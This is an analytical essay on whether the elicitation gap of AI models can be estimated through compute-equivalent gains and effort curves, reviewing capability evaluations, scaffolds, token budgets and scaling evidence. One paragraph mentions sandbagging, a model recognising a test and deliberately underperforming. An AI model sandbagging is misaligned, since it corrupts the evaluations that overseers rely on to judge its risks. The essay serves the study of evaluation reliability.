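# Whether the AI elicitation gap can be estimated through compute-equivalent gains and effort curves

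## What the elicitation gap is and what an estimate must supply

The elicitation gap of an AI model is the difference between the performance that testers measured and the best performance that a specified actor could get from the same model within a specified time and budget. The term comes from the study of capability evaluations, which developers, governments and independent organisations use to find out what a model can do, and in particular whether it could help with something dangerous such as a cyberattack. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its abilities. For example, a user who gets a wrong total from a chatbot may get the right one from the same model by asking it to work through the sum step by step.

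*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, traces the idea of an elicitation gap to Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test models independently, and to the UK government's AI Security Institute. All three observed that a model that fails when given only a question often succeeds once testers give it tools and better instructions. It is fairly easy to show that this gap exists but much harder to estimate its size.

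### How a capability evaluation works

An evaluation starts from a set of tasks with checkable answers. Testers connect the model to software that gives it each task, and let it work until it submits an answer or uses up its allowance. They then score each result and average the scores. METR (2024) did this with 195 tasks, which included building a small web service, repairing a faulty server and answering hard science questions with access to a browser. The models, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long out of date, but the experiment clearly illustrates the parts of an evaluation.

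A language model on its own only produces text, so METR wrapped each model in a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and memory and organises its steps. The scaffold ran the commands that the model wrote, showed it the output and prompted it for the next action. Each attempt also had a token budget, which limited the model to 500,000 tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one.

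A model's training compute is the amount of calculation used to train it. The developer pays for this once, and users' questions don't add to it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of GPT-4's training compute at about $50 million. The paper studies post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a finished model's performance without training a new model from scratch, such as teaching a chatbot to use a calculator. Other enhancements change the prompt, add a scaffold, pick the best of several candidate answers, or produce better data for fine-tuning, a short further round of training on selected examples. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 per cent of the original training, so many people who can't afford to build a leading model can still improve one.

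In METR's experiment the score moved a long way while the underlying model stayed put. Raw GPT-4, before OpenAI's own post-training, solved 5 per cent of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30 per cent in a similarly simple scaffold. METR's most elaborate scaffold, which had more tools and chose among eight candidate actions at every step, reached 38 per cent, although the last increase was not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training was worth about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. (*Frontier Lag* credits METR with showing that elicitation matters much more than the model version. These particular figures support only rough parity.)

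### Why a failure may reflect the test

In guidelines published alongside the experiment, METR (2024) sorted failures by how easily testers could fix them. "Spurious" failures have little to do with ability. For example, a bug may cut off the task instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. Testers should fix these failures before reporting a score. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR also described tradeoffs, such as a model that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would fix that failure but might make it fail another task.

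METR's definition of a "real" failure covers limits of the model and also limits of the scaffold, if a better scaffold would take a lot of labour to design. A "real" failure can therefore disappear when somebody does that labour. METR acknowledged that it had based the scheme on experience and had not confirmed it by experiment.

Sometimes rewording a question is enough to change whether a model answers it correctly. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on the original questions with the share it answers correctly in at least one paraphrase, and reports a substantial difference. Some of this difference may be luck, because each paraphrase gives the model another chance to guess correctly. A model guessing at random among four options would be right 25 per cent of the time on one wording, but would be right at least once in five independent guesses 76 per cent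 of the time.

A larger token budget can also raise scores, but the size of the gain varies between benchmarks and can't be determined from the original scores alone. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare the usual practice of one submission on a modest budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. They gave recent models far more tokens than is customary. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised the average score by 11.7 percentage points, though the gain varied widely between models and the sample had only twelve problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test whose customary budget is already large,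 nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points.

### Scores as lower bounds

Solving a task shows that a model can do it, but failing shows only that the model did not solve it with that prompt, scaffold and budget. A measured score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes from this that it is difficult to establish with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task.

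The bound holds only if the successes are genuine. A model may have memorised the answers from its training data, which would make its score too high. Help during the test can also inflate the score. In half the conditions of their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again. This is a fair test of what the model can do for an attacker who can see whether an exploit works, but it overstates what the model can do for a user who has no way to check its answers.

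Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turn the idea into a small model. Suppose that danger lies on a single scale, that an AI system's true level is $y_t$, and that the tests report the highest level they detected, $\hat{y}$. If tests never credit a system with more than it can do, then $\hat{y}$ cannot exceed $y_t$, and the average error, $E[\hat{y}] - y_t$, is zero or negative. In the simplest version, where the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the probability of missing a threshold that the system has already passed by a distance $d$ is

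$$P(\text{miss}) = e^{-kd},$$

with $k$ standing for the sensitivity of the tests. Take $k = 2$, an invented value. A system half a unit past the threshold escapes notice 37 per cent of the time, and a system one full unit past it 14 per cent. Under-elicitation thus shows up as a late warning. The formula is tidy, but everything depends on $k$, and Bova and colleagues concede that quantifying the distribution accurately will usually be challenging.

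### The gap as a formula

Write $S_0$ for the measured score, $M$ for the set of elicitation methods open to an actor, and $b$ for the actor's budget, which covers tokens, money and engineers' time. Let $S(m, b)$ be the best score that method $m$ reaches while spending no more than $b$. The elicitation gap is then

$$G = \max_{m \in M} S(m, b) - S_0.$$

The words "no more than" are there because longer runs sometimes make performance worse, and a sensible actor would stop early.

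This formula gives $G$ a value only once someone fixes the actor, the budget and the date. In METR's figures for GPT-4, the gap from the raw model's 5 per cent is roughly 25 points for an actor who can match OpenAI's post-training, and roughly 33 for one who also has METR's best scaffold. Starting from the released version's 30 per cent, the gap for an actor with that scaffold is 8 points. A statement that "GPT-4's elicitation gap is 25 points" would therefore be meaningless without the starting version, actor, budget and date.

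The choice of actor depends on the danger being assessed. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes dangerous-capability testing as a way to find out what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that malicious actors differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. Someone who has stolen a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can fine-tune it, while a chatbot subscriber may have little beyond prompts.

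Developers who sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, commit to matching the elicitation abilities of the misusers relevant to each risk scenario. The Code's glossary describes one group of attackers as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, though for the separate purpose of protecting companies against intruders. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, so if such a group put the same resources into elicitation, its $b$ could easily exceed the testers'.

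The date matters because $M$ grows. *The Elicitation Game* notes numerous cases in which people elicited previously hidden capabilities from models, sometimes long after release. If anyone can download a model's weights, there is no natural cutoff date for $M$. $S_0$ also means little without a record of how the testers obtained it, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that evaluation reports document the elicitation procedure, system version and test environment.

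### Three parts of the gap

The shortfall can arise because testers gave known methods too little effort, because they did not try other known methods, or because the best method does not exist yet. Let $T$ be the methods that the testers tried and $K$ all the methods that the actor could have used on the day of the test. $M$ then contains $K$ and whatever becomes available by the chosen date. This gives

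$$G = G_{\text{effort}} + G_{\text{untried}} + G_{\text{future}},$$

where $G_{\text{effort}}$ is the improvement from using the methods in $T$ with the full budget $b$, $G_{\text{untried}}$ is the further improvement from choosing freely in $K$, and $G_{\text{future}}$ is what the additional methods in $M$ contribute.

Suppose testers measure a score of 40. Their own scaffold would have reached 52 with the actor's full budget, a published scaffold they never ran would have reached 60, and a technique devised within the year will reach 70. The gap is then 30 points, of which 12 come from effort, 8 from untried existing methods and 10 from future ones. More testing today could uncover the first 20 points but not the 10 that depend on future methods.

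None of the parts can be negative if the actor has everything the testers had, but a weak actor may have less. For example, if the testers fine-tuned the model and the actor can only type prompts, the score may overstate what that actor could achieve, which would make $G$ negative.

The parts of the gap can look very different within one study, as they did in METR's experiment. The success rate had levelled off at 500,000 tokens, so more tokens in the same scaffolds would probably have added little, and $G_{\text{effort}}$ was small in that respect. But METR also listed obvious techniques it had not used, such as fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations, and it lacked full access to the weights. It tentatively concluded that dramatic improvements over a competently fine-tuned model were not easy to get, but it also expected substantial headroom to remain. Both can be true, because the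 flat curve is evidence only about $G_{\text{effort}}$, not about the rest of the gap. McFadyen and colleagues give the same warning about their own flat curves.

All this concerns under-elicitation, where the testers' work falls short. A model may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code lists under-elicitation and sandbagging as separate risks. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* similarly distinguishes a model that strategically interferes with its training from "more boring failures", such as fine-tuning that needs more examples than the testers have.

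### Why anyone wants a number

Many safety policies are if-then commitments, in which a developer agrees in advance to take specific steps, such as tightening security or pausing further training, if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, wrote in a 2025 call for research that these commitments depend on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations should aim for reliable upper bounds on performance within available budgets. A test gives a lower bound, so an estimate of the elicitation gap has to cover the distance between that and the upper bound.

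Suppose the danger threshold in the invented example is 65. The measured 40 is well below it, and the 60 that existing methods could reach is also below it. Only the 70 is above it, so the decision depends entirely on $G_{\text{future}}$, the one part that no experiment could have measured at the time.

If the developer treats 40 as the model's limit and releases it, the public bears the risk from any capability the evaluation missed. If the developer acts early, it accepts delay and pays for security that may prove unnecessary. Davidson and colleagues favour acting early, with a "safety buffer" that triggers protective measures below the level known to be hazardous. METR's guidelines ask evaluators to declare that their margin is sufficient, and suggest that another team later try to beat their score. Neither specifies how large the margin should be. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic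 risks can and cannot do* (2024) says that protection has to go beyond the lower bound, but that no one can be certain how far.

Two kinds of estimate are meant to measure the size of the elicitation gap. One expresses the benefit of an enhancement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise performance by the same amount. The other plots performance against tokens, attempts, money or engineers' time, and extrapolates this effort curve beyond the tested range.

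Economists following Frank Knight distinguish risk, where a well-founded probability is available, as it is for a roulette wheel, from Knightian uncertainty, where no such probability is available. Testers can run a known scaffold a thousand times and count the successes, but they have no trials of a method that nobody has invented, so a probability for $G_{\text{future}}$ needs some other foundation.

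## How a compute-equivalent gain is calculated, and when it fails

Gains on different tests are hard to compare. Ten percentage points on competition mathematics may reflect a much larger advance than ten points on a general knowledge quiz, and some tests don't use percentages. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for post-training enhancements, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which expresses each improvement as a multiple of training compute.

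Hernandez and Brown estimated in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years. Such estimates rely on scaling laws, the fairly regular relationships researchers have found between a model's training compute and its performance. Davidson and colleagues applied this way of measuring progress to enhancements, using scores from other people's papers and running no experiments of their own.

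### Four steps to a multiple

The calculation goes as follows:

1. Train a model with compute $C$ and measure its performance $p$ without the enhancement.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new performance, $p^*$.
3. Estimate $C'$, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would also reach $p^*$.
4. Divide one by the other:

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

If the enhanced model does as well as a plain one trained with five times the compute, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 5. The training has to be compute-optimal throughout, meaning the developer splits the compute between a larger model and more training text to get the best performance. Some model families also improve faster with compute than others, so each CEG is specific to a model family as well as a test.

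Most of this is ordinary measurement and arithmetic, but $C'$ is hard to determine because it describes a model that may never have been trained. Davidson and colleagues either found a bound for $C'$ or fitted a curve to estimate it.

### A bound from a small model that wins

Suppose a small model with the enhancement beats a larger model without it. If performance rises with compute, a plain model would need more compute than the larger one had in order to catch up, so

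$$\text{CEG} > \frac{C_{\text{large}}}{C_{\text{small}}}.$$

The clearest case is a maths verifier that Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021. They had a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 attempt 7,500 word problems, then fine-tuned the same model to predict how likely each solution was to be correct. In the test, the original model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the team submitted the one the verifier rated highest. With the verifier, a model with a nominal 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) did better than a model with 175 billion parameters that they had only fine-tuned to give correct answers.

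OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens, so training compute is proportional to the number of parameters. The larger model has 175 billion parameters and the smaller has 6.7 billion, so the larger one took about 26 times as much compute to train. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore more than 26.

Training the verifier took about 0.05 per cent of the compute used to train the original model. Inference, the computation a model uses to answer a question, required about 200 times as much compute as before, which is consistent with writing 100 solutions and rating each one. That would be too expensive for a company answering millions of questions a day. Someone who needs the answer to one dangerous question could easily afford it, because even 200 times the usual compute for one answer is tiny compared with training a model.

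### An estimate from a curve

Often no convenient pair of models exists, or the winner wins by so much that the bound is uninformative. Davidson and colleagues then assumed that performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds $s$ points, an enhancement that adds $\Delta$ points has

$$\text{CEG} = 10^{\Delta/s}.$$

They used this on a later improvement to verifiers. Cobbe and colleagues had taught theirs to predict whether the final answer was right, so it earned credit for approving bad reasoning that happened to end well. Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people check every step of each solution instead, and trained the verifier to predict those judgements. This process-based feedback improved the score by about 8 points, from a starting point of 52 per cent. A larger model with the old kind of verifier scored 72 per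 cent, and had used roughly 200 times as much pre-training compute. (Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.)

So a factor of 200 in compute was worth 20 points, and the enhancement was worth 8. On a straight line, the gain is

$$200^{8/20} \approx 8.$$

The calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. If the true improvement were 6 points, the answer would be about 5, and if it were 10 points, it would be 14. The data also can't show whether the relationship is a straight line, because a line can be drawn through any two points. The 8-point improvement does at least lie within the 20-point range between the two models. For LATS, a scaffold that explores several lines of action and learns from failures, Davidson and colleagues had to convert a 39-point gain on a question-answering test using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were only 15 points apart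 for an estimated tenfold difference in compute. The line gives $10^{39/15}$, or about 400, but most of the 39-point gain lies outside the observed range. They describe the estimate as very uncertain and leave it out of their summary table.

Minerva allows a direct comparison of the two approaches. Lewkowycz and colleagues (2022) made it by fine-tuning Google's PaLM on scientific papers, taking care to keep the mathematical notation that ordinary data cleaning tends to strip out. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which gives a bound of 67. The log-linear estimate for the same fine-tuning and test is 1,700. When Minerva also used majority voting, answering each problem many times and submitting its most common answer, the estimate rose to 1,200,000.

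On GSM8K, the set of word problems that Cobbe and colleagues used, the corresponding estimates are 5 and 6. Davidson and colleagues concede that some of the Minerva figures look implausibly high and that the straight line probably doesn't describe how PaLM improves. They fall back on the lower bound, which supports only the claim that the gain on MATH is more than 67.

Davidson and colleagues' other estimates mostly fall between 5 and 30, with a few far higher. The table below gives a selection. One-time cost is the fine-tuning compute as a share of the original training compute, and inference cost is a multiple of the cost without the enhancement.

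| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Few-shot prompting: putting solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark; about 2 on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| LATS agent scaffold | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 |
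| AlphaCode: better fine-tuning and selection of candidate programs | About 6 on a coding test | 0.45% | Under 2 |
| Orca: fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 |
| InstructGPT: fine-tuning on human demonstrations and preferences | Over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many other tests | 0.31% | 1 |

Some of these gains rest on weak evidence. AlphaCode's gain of 6 comes from a small model that solved 7.5 per cent of the problems with the enhancements, while a larger model without them solved 6.7 per cent. However, the small model also stayed ahead when both produced more candidate programs. InstructGPT's gain is based on how often human raters preferred its answers, which is what its developers had trained it to maximise.

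### When extra compute barely helps

The formula $10^{\Delta/s}$ shows how a CEG can reach a number like 1,200,000. An enhancement that adds 20 points has a CEG of 100 if each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, 10,000 if it adds 5, and ten billion if it adds 2. The enhancement adds the same 20 points in all three cases, so a very large CEG may mean only that plain models barely improved on the task as they grew.

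The results are even stranger when baseline performance falls as models get larger. Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step, using data on two models with 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. Without the technique, the larger model did worse than the smaller one on Aqua, a set of algebra problems. The fitted line therefore sloped downwards, and the CEG came out at 0.05, which would make chain of thought equivalent to cutting training compute by 95 per cent. Yet the technique raised the larger model's score by more than 10 percentage points, and Davidson and colleagues rightly call the estimate meaningless.

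A very large CEG, such as a million, also implies a plain model that could not exist, at least not by scaling up the same method. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that there isn't enough text to pre-train a leading model with many orders of magnitude more compute than today's.

This matters for the elicitation gap because a CEG is useful only if it carries over to another test, such as a test of a dangerous skill on which nobody has tried the enhancement. On the test where the enhancement was measured, the score difference already gives the gap in points. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points on the dangerous-skill test. We would then estimate that Minerva's fine-tuning would add 7 points there if we used its CEG from GSM8K, but 32 points if we used the one from MATH, even though both are maths tests and the enhancement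 and models are identical.

Davidson and colleagues say that a CEG of 5 on one test doesn't mean an enhancement is as useful overall as five times the compute. More compute tends to improve a model at nearly everything, while an enhancement such as a calculator helps only with arithmetic.

### A gain that changes with scale

If an enhancement helps large models more or less than it helps small ones, the CEG is no longer a single number, and two sensible definitions of it give different values. The first, used above, is the extra compute that a plain model would need to match the enhanced one. The second is the compute that a developer could save by using the enhancement to reach only the plain model's performance.

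Suppose a plain model scores 40 and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, while with the enhancement it scores 50 and gains 15. The plain model needs ten times the compute to reach 50, so the CEG on the first definition is 10. The enhanced model could reach 40 with about a fifth of its compute, so the CEG on the second definition is 4.6. With a hundred times as much compute, the two models score 60 and 80, and the CEGs become 100 and about 22. If the enhanced model also gained 10 points per tenfold increase, all four CEGs would be 10.

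Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect in controlled experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained Transformers, the network design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design, at a range of small sizes. They tuned the learning rate for each design and used the saving definition of the CEG. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder level. When they extended the trends to the compute budgets of 2023, even an early version of the Transformer came out 352 times as efficient as the LSTM. Most of the smaller changes they tested, such as different ways of normalising the numbers inside the network, were worth less than a factor of 2, and as a group their gains barely depended on scale.

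The largest of these models had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review by Anson Ho, calls the extrapolation heroic because the experiments stopped at about $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations and the conclusions extend to $10^{23}$. Ho used an earlier version of the paper, whose trends gave a total gain of more than 20,000 at $10^{23}$ operations. The revised paper gives 3,360 for 2023 budgets, which are about an eighth of that size. So the increase in gain with scale is well supported over the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, but its size at the frontier is much less certain.

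Their most awkward result for anyone who wants a single figure is that the CEG depends on the choice of reference. In one example, developers train a series of modern models that activate only part of the network for each token, using more compute every year. The models' CEG grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. A reader who saw only the first figure would think that developers were inventing better methods every year, when they are using the same method at ever larger scale.

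Small experiments can also miss the techniques that help leading models most. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorts advances by whether they depend on large amounts of compute. The compute-dependent advances had improved leading models the most, but in the paper's own tests they did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a similar experiment on a cut-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Measuring a CEG of 1 at that size would not justify assuming the same for a model a thousand times larger.

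The choice of test matters under controlled conditions too. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han trained models on every combination of a set of model designs and training texts from 2019 to 2025. At $10^{19}$ operations, better data was equivalent to 12.0 times as much compute, and better designs to 3.7 times as much. They found the best split between model size and amount of data for each combination, which removes one of the main weaknesses in the 2023 estimates. Yet models trained on the Pile, a corpus rich in scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did much worse than those trained on an older collection of ordinary web pages. Patel and Han think this is because their test consisted mainly of multiple-choice questions in everyday English, and they expect a coding test to give very different multiples.

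All these experiments changed how a model is trained from scratch, so they are evidence about the measure and not about elicitation. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying elicitation in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pre-trained small language models on records of human chess games and then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and an automatic check rewards correct answers. Across 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, the models pre-trained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

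*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a seemingly opposite result, in which the gain from reinforcement learning shrank as pre-training covered more of the tasks and was largest when the model had seen a limited number of hard problems. The findings may be compatible. Shen and colleagues fitted their trend to puzzles of intermediate difficulty, which their models were far from mastering, and they saw the slope flatten on easy puzzles that the stronger models could nearly all solve. Reinforcement learning may require a model that is already competent but still has room to improve. Whether the gain grows or shrinks with pre-training, a CEG measured on last year's model is an unreliable estimate for this year's.

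Shen and colleagues also found that the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on the number of attempts. It improved every model's chance of solving a puzzle at the first attempt. For the larger models, it hardly changed the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in sixteen attempts, and sometimes lowered it slightly, while more pre-training often raised it. They didn't calculate a CEG, but on their data, reinforcement learning would have a large CEG for a user with one attempt and a CEG near 1 for a user who can try sixteen times and check the results, as many attackers can.

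### Weak and missing comparisons

When the larger model in a comparison is poorly trained, the smaller one beats it too easily. Many models from before 2022 had this problem. That year, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers should increase the amount of training text in proportion to the number of parameters, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Google had instead trained every size of PaLM on the same 780 billion tokens, which is almost 100 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter model but fewer than 1.5 for the largest. Google could have trained a better model with the compute it used for the largest one.

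The first estimate for chain-of-thought prompting used PaLM. On two sets of maths word problems, the technique improved the 62-billion-parameter model by more than scaling to 540 billion parameters did, so Davidson and colleagues recorded a CEG of more than 9. With newer Anthropic models, which were probably less undertrained, they got values between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests (all but Aqua), with an average of 1.5. Better training does not explain the whole drop, because the newer tests were also less mathematical, and chain of thought helps most with mathematics. The verifier's CEG of 26 has the same weakness as the PaLM figure, because GPT-3's largest version, like PaLM's, was trained on no more text than the smaller ones. Nobody has redone the verifier calculation with a better-trained family of models.

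The CEG is undefined for some enhancements. A bare language model can't run a program or open a web page, however much compute went into its training, so no value of $C'$ exists for a scaffold that lets it do so. Davidson and colleagues therefore give no figure for many scaffolds, including agents that play Minecraft or plan chemical syntheses, and suggest comparing one scaffold with another instead. This seriously limits the use of CEGs for estimating elicitation gaps, because METR's tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, and many of the tasks in tests for dangerous capabilities require actions that a bare model can't take.

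Selective reporting can also inflate CEG estimates. Davidson and colleagues note that researchers tend to test a technique they invented where it works best, and are more likely to include a larger plain model for comparison if their own model beats it. Their own procedure adds a third bias, because when a paper allowed several comparisons on one test, they generally kept the highest CEG. Keeping the highest is legitimate if each comparison is a lower bound on the same constant, but if the CEG changes with scale, it selects the scale at which the enhancement looks best.

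They reply that individual estimates are noisy but informative in aggregate, and that together they show cheap enhancements delivering improvements that would otherwise take ten or a hundred times the pre-training compute. This is partly right, because errors in different directions tend to cancel out. But undertrained baselines and selective reporting push nearly all the estimates upwards, and if every figure is three times too high, so is the median. The estimates that are only lower bounds pull the median down by an unknown amount. The collection does show that cheap techniques sometimes produced improvements that would have been very expensive to get from pre-training, but it is much weaker evidence that a typical CEG is 10 rather than 3.

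### What reasoning models changed

The models in these examples date from about 2020 to 2023, when pre-training took up 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. It was therefore reasonable to treat a finished model's training compute as fixed, and enhancements as additions that took little compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on regulation, predicted that such additions would bring gradual improvement but would not let models skip several generations of scaling.

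In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to work through a problem at length before answering. It scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, while GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on, scored 48 per cent. Epoch AI thinks the additional training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

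Epoch AI estimated a CEG for this step in August 2025. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's earlier models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. The CEG on GPQA Diamond was about 9. For Anthropic's Claude models, Epoch AI assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and found values from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. OpenAI had traditionally used about 100 times more compute for each new generation of GPT, so a factor of 10 is equivalent to about half a generation. By this measure, the first reasoning models were consistent with the 2024 forecast.

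An S-shaped curve is more realistic than a straight line, since no score can exceed 100 per cent, but it is flat at both ends. If each tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of a correct answer, an improvement of four percentage points has a CEG of 1.4 when it starts from 50 per cent and 32 when it starts from 95 per cent. o1 scored 95 per cent on the hardest section of the MATH test, so a few mislabelled questions could change the estimate considerably.

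Epoch AI had more basic doubts about its own figures. Reasoning models do better partly because they write much more before answering. In the Claude comparison, extended thinking multiplied output length by 10 to 20. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain, so a tenfold gain would be the product of two factors of about 3.2. The CEG therefore depends on the token budget and tended to rise with it. Gains also differed by a factor of 4 between two tests for the same model, and about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no benefit.

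Since then, reinforcement learning has grown into a major part of training. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much of it for o3 as for o1. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that it was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon take up most of the training compute in leading models. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis claims, in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of progress therefore came from post-training alone. Epoch AI thinks it quite possible that o3 had a different base, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed which is right.

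GPT-5 shows that the relationship between training compute and capability has weakened. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but still outperformed it on many useful tasks. It gives the example of a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, a model with the same $2 million of post-training but only $20 million of pre-training could perform equally well.

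This makes the denominator of the CEG ambiguous. Suppose a base model used 100 units of compute in pre-training, and reasoning training brings it level with a plain model pre-trained with 1,000 units. If the reasoning training used 20 units, the CEG is 10 when $C$ covers only pre-training and 8.3 when it covers both stages. If it used 100 units, the CEG is still 10 when $C$ covers only pre-training, but falls to 5 when it covers both. Outsiders often don't know how much compute the reasoning training used. Even for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developer has published an unusual amount about it, estimates of the reinforcement learning compute range from 3.75 per cent of pre-training compute in *Predictable GRPO* to about 20 per cent in Epoch AI's account. A smaller model may also have been trained on a larger one's outputs, as Orca was, and the usual totals leave out the compute used to train the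 larger model.

The numerator has also become harder to estimate. The curve for $C'$ requires plain models of increasing size, but developers now give reasoning training to most of their leading models. In 2025, Epoch AI already had too few data points to fit a curve for DeepSeek, Grok or Qwen.

A CEG for reasoning training also applies to a different actor than the CEGs in the 2023 paper do. Anyone with a chatbot subscription can add solved examples to a prompt, but only developers and other organisations with a great deal of money and access to the model's weights can run reinforcement learning at a fifth of the cost of pre-training. A tester who added the full factor of 10 to an ordinary user's elicitation gap would overstate what that user could do.

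In February 2026, Ho collected the published estimates for post-training and found only the 2023 figures (usually 5 to 30 for a single technique, in Ho's summary), the factor of about 10 for early reasoning models, and an informal guess from Anthropic, given without reasoning. Ho found too little public data on post-training compute to work out a reliable trend.

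## Combining gains and projecting them forward

Someone who has a model's weights can apply several enhancements at once and add new ones as researchers publish them. Individual CEGs are not enough to work out the combined gain or how fast it grows. Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate both in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), written for SaferAI, an organisation that quantifies AI risk. They warned that the work was incomplete and contained a lot of guesswork, and said they were publishing it to get feedback.

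### One model, later enhancements

Projecting gains forward means estimating how well a model released in one year would perform with the enhancements of later years. This matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief steals them, because the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. The estimate is similar to $G_{\text{future}}$, the part of the elicitation gap that comes from future methods, but it is measured in units of training compute instead of points.

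Suppose a developer releases a model's weights in 2024. By 2026, new scaffolds and fine-tuning data have raised the model's score as much as training with 1,000 times the compute would have, using only the enhancements available in 2024. The new enhancements then have a total CEG of 1,000, or three orders of magnitude.

Published results rarely isolate this quantity, because researchers tend to test a new enhancement on whatever model is current. For example, the few-shot prompting results come from GPT-3, and the LATS results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A series of such results mixes progress in enhancements with changes in the models. This matters because the same enhancement can help one model more than another. Lifland and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning improves GPT-3.5 more than it improves GPT-4.

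GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two recent Chinese models, allow a cleaner comparison because they share the same pre-trained base and differ only in their later training. *Priced Guidance* (2026) measures how much guidance, in bits, a model needs before it produces the idea behind a research paper. On a set of 40 papers, the median fell from 100.6 bits with GLM-5.2 to 53.4 with GLM-5.3. This is the right kind of evidence, but one pair of versions can't establish a trend.

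### From single gains to category totals

Lifland and colleagues collected 19 enhancements dating from May 2020 to October 2023, many of them from Davidson and colleagues. They sorted the enhancements into five categories: tools, prompting, scaffolding, fine-tuning data, and methods of choosing among candidate solutions.

They tried to convert each CEG into a value for an "average task", because CEGs vary so much between tests. They considered five kinds of test most relevant to risk: question answering, common-sense reasoning, mathematics, coding, and collections of many benchmarks. If an enhancement helped with only one kind, they counted a fifth of its CEG, and if it helped with two, they counted two fifths. WebGPT, a model fine-tuned to use a web browser, had a CEG of more than 15 on one set of questions and more than 220 on another. They settled on 20 for question answering, assumed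 that browsing would also help a little elsewhere, and multiplied by two fifths to get 8.

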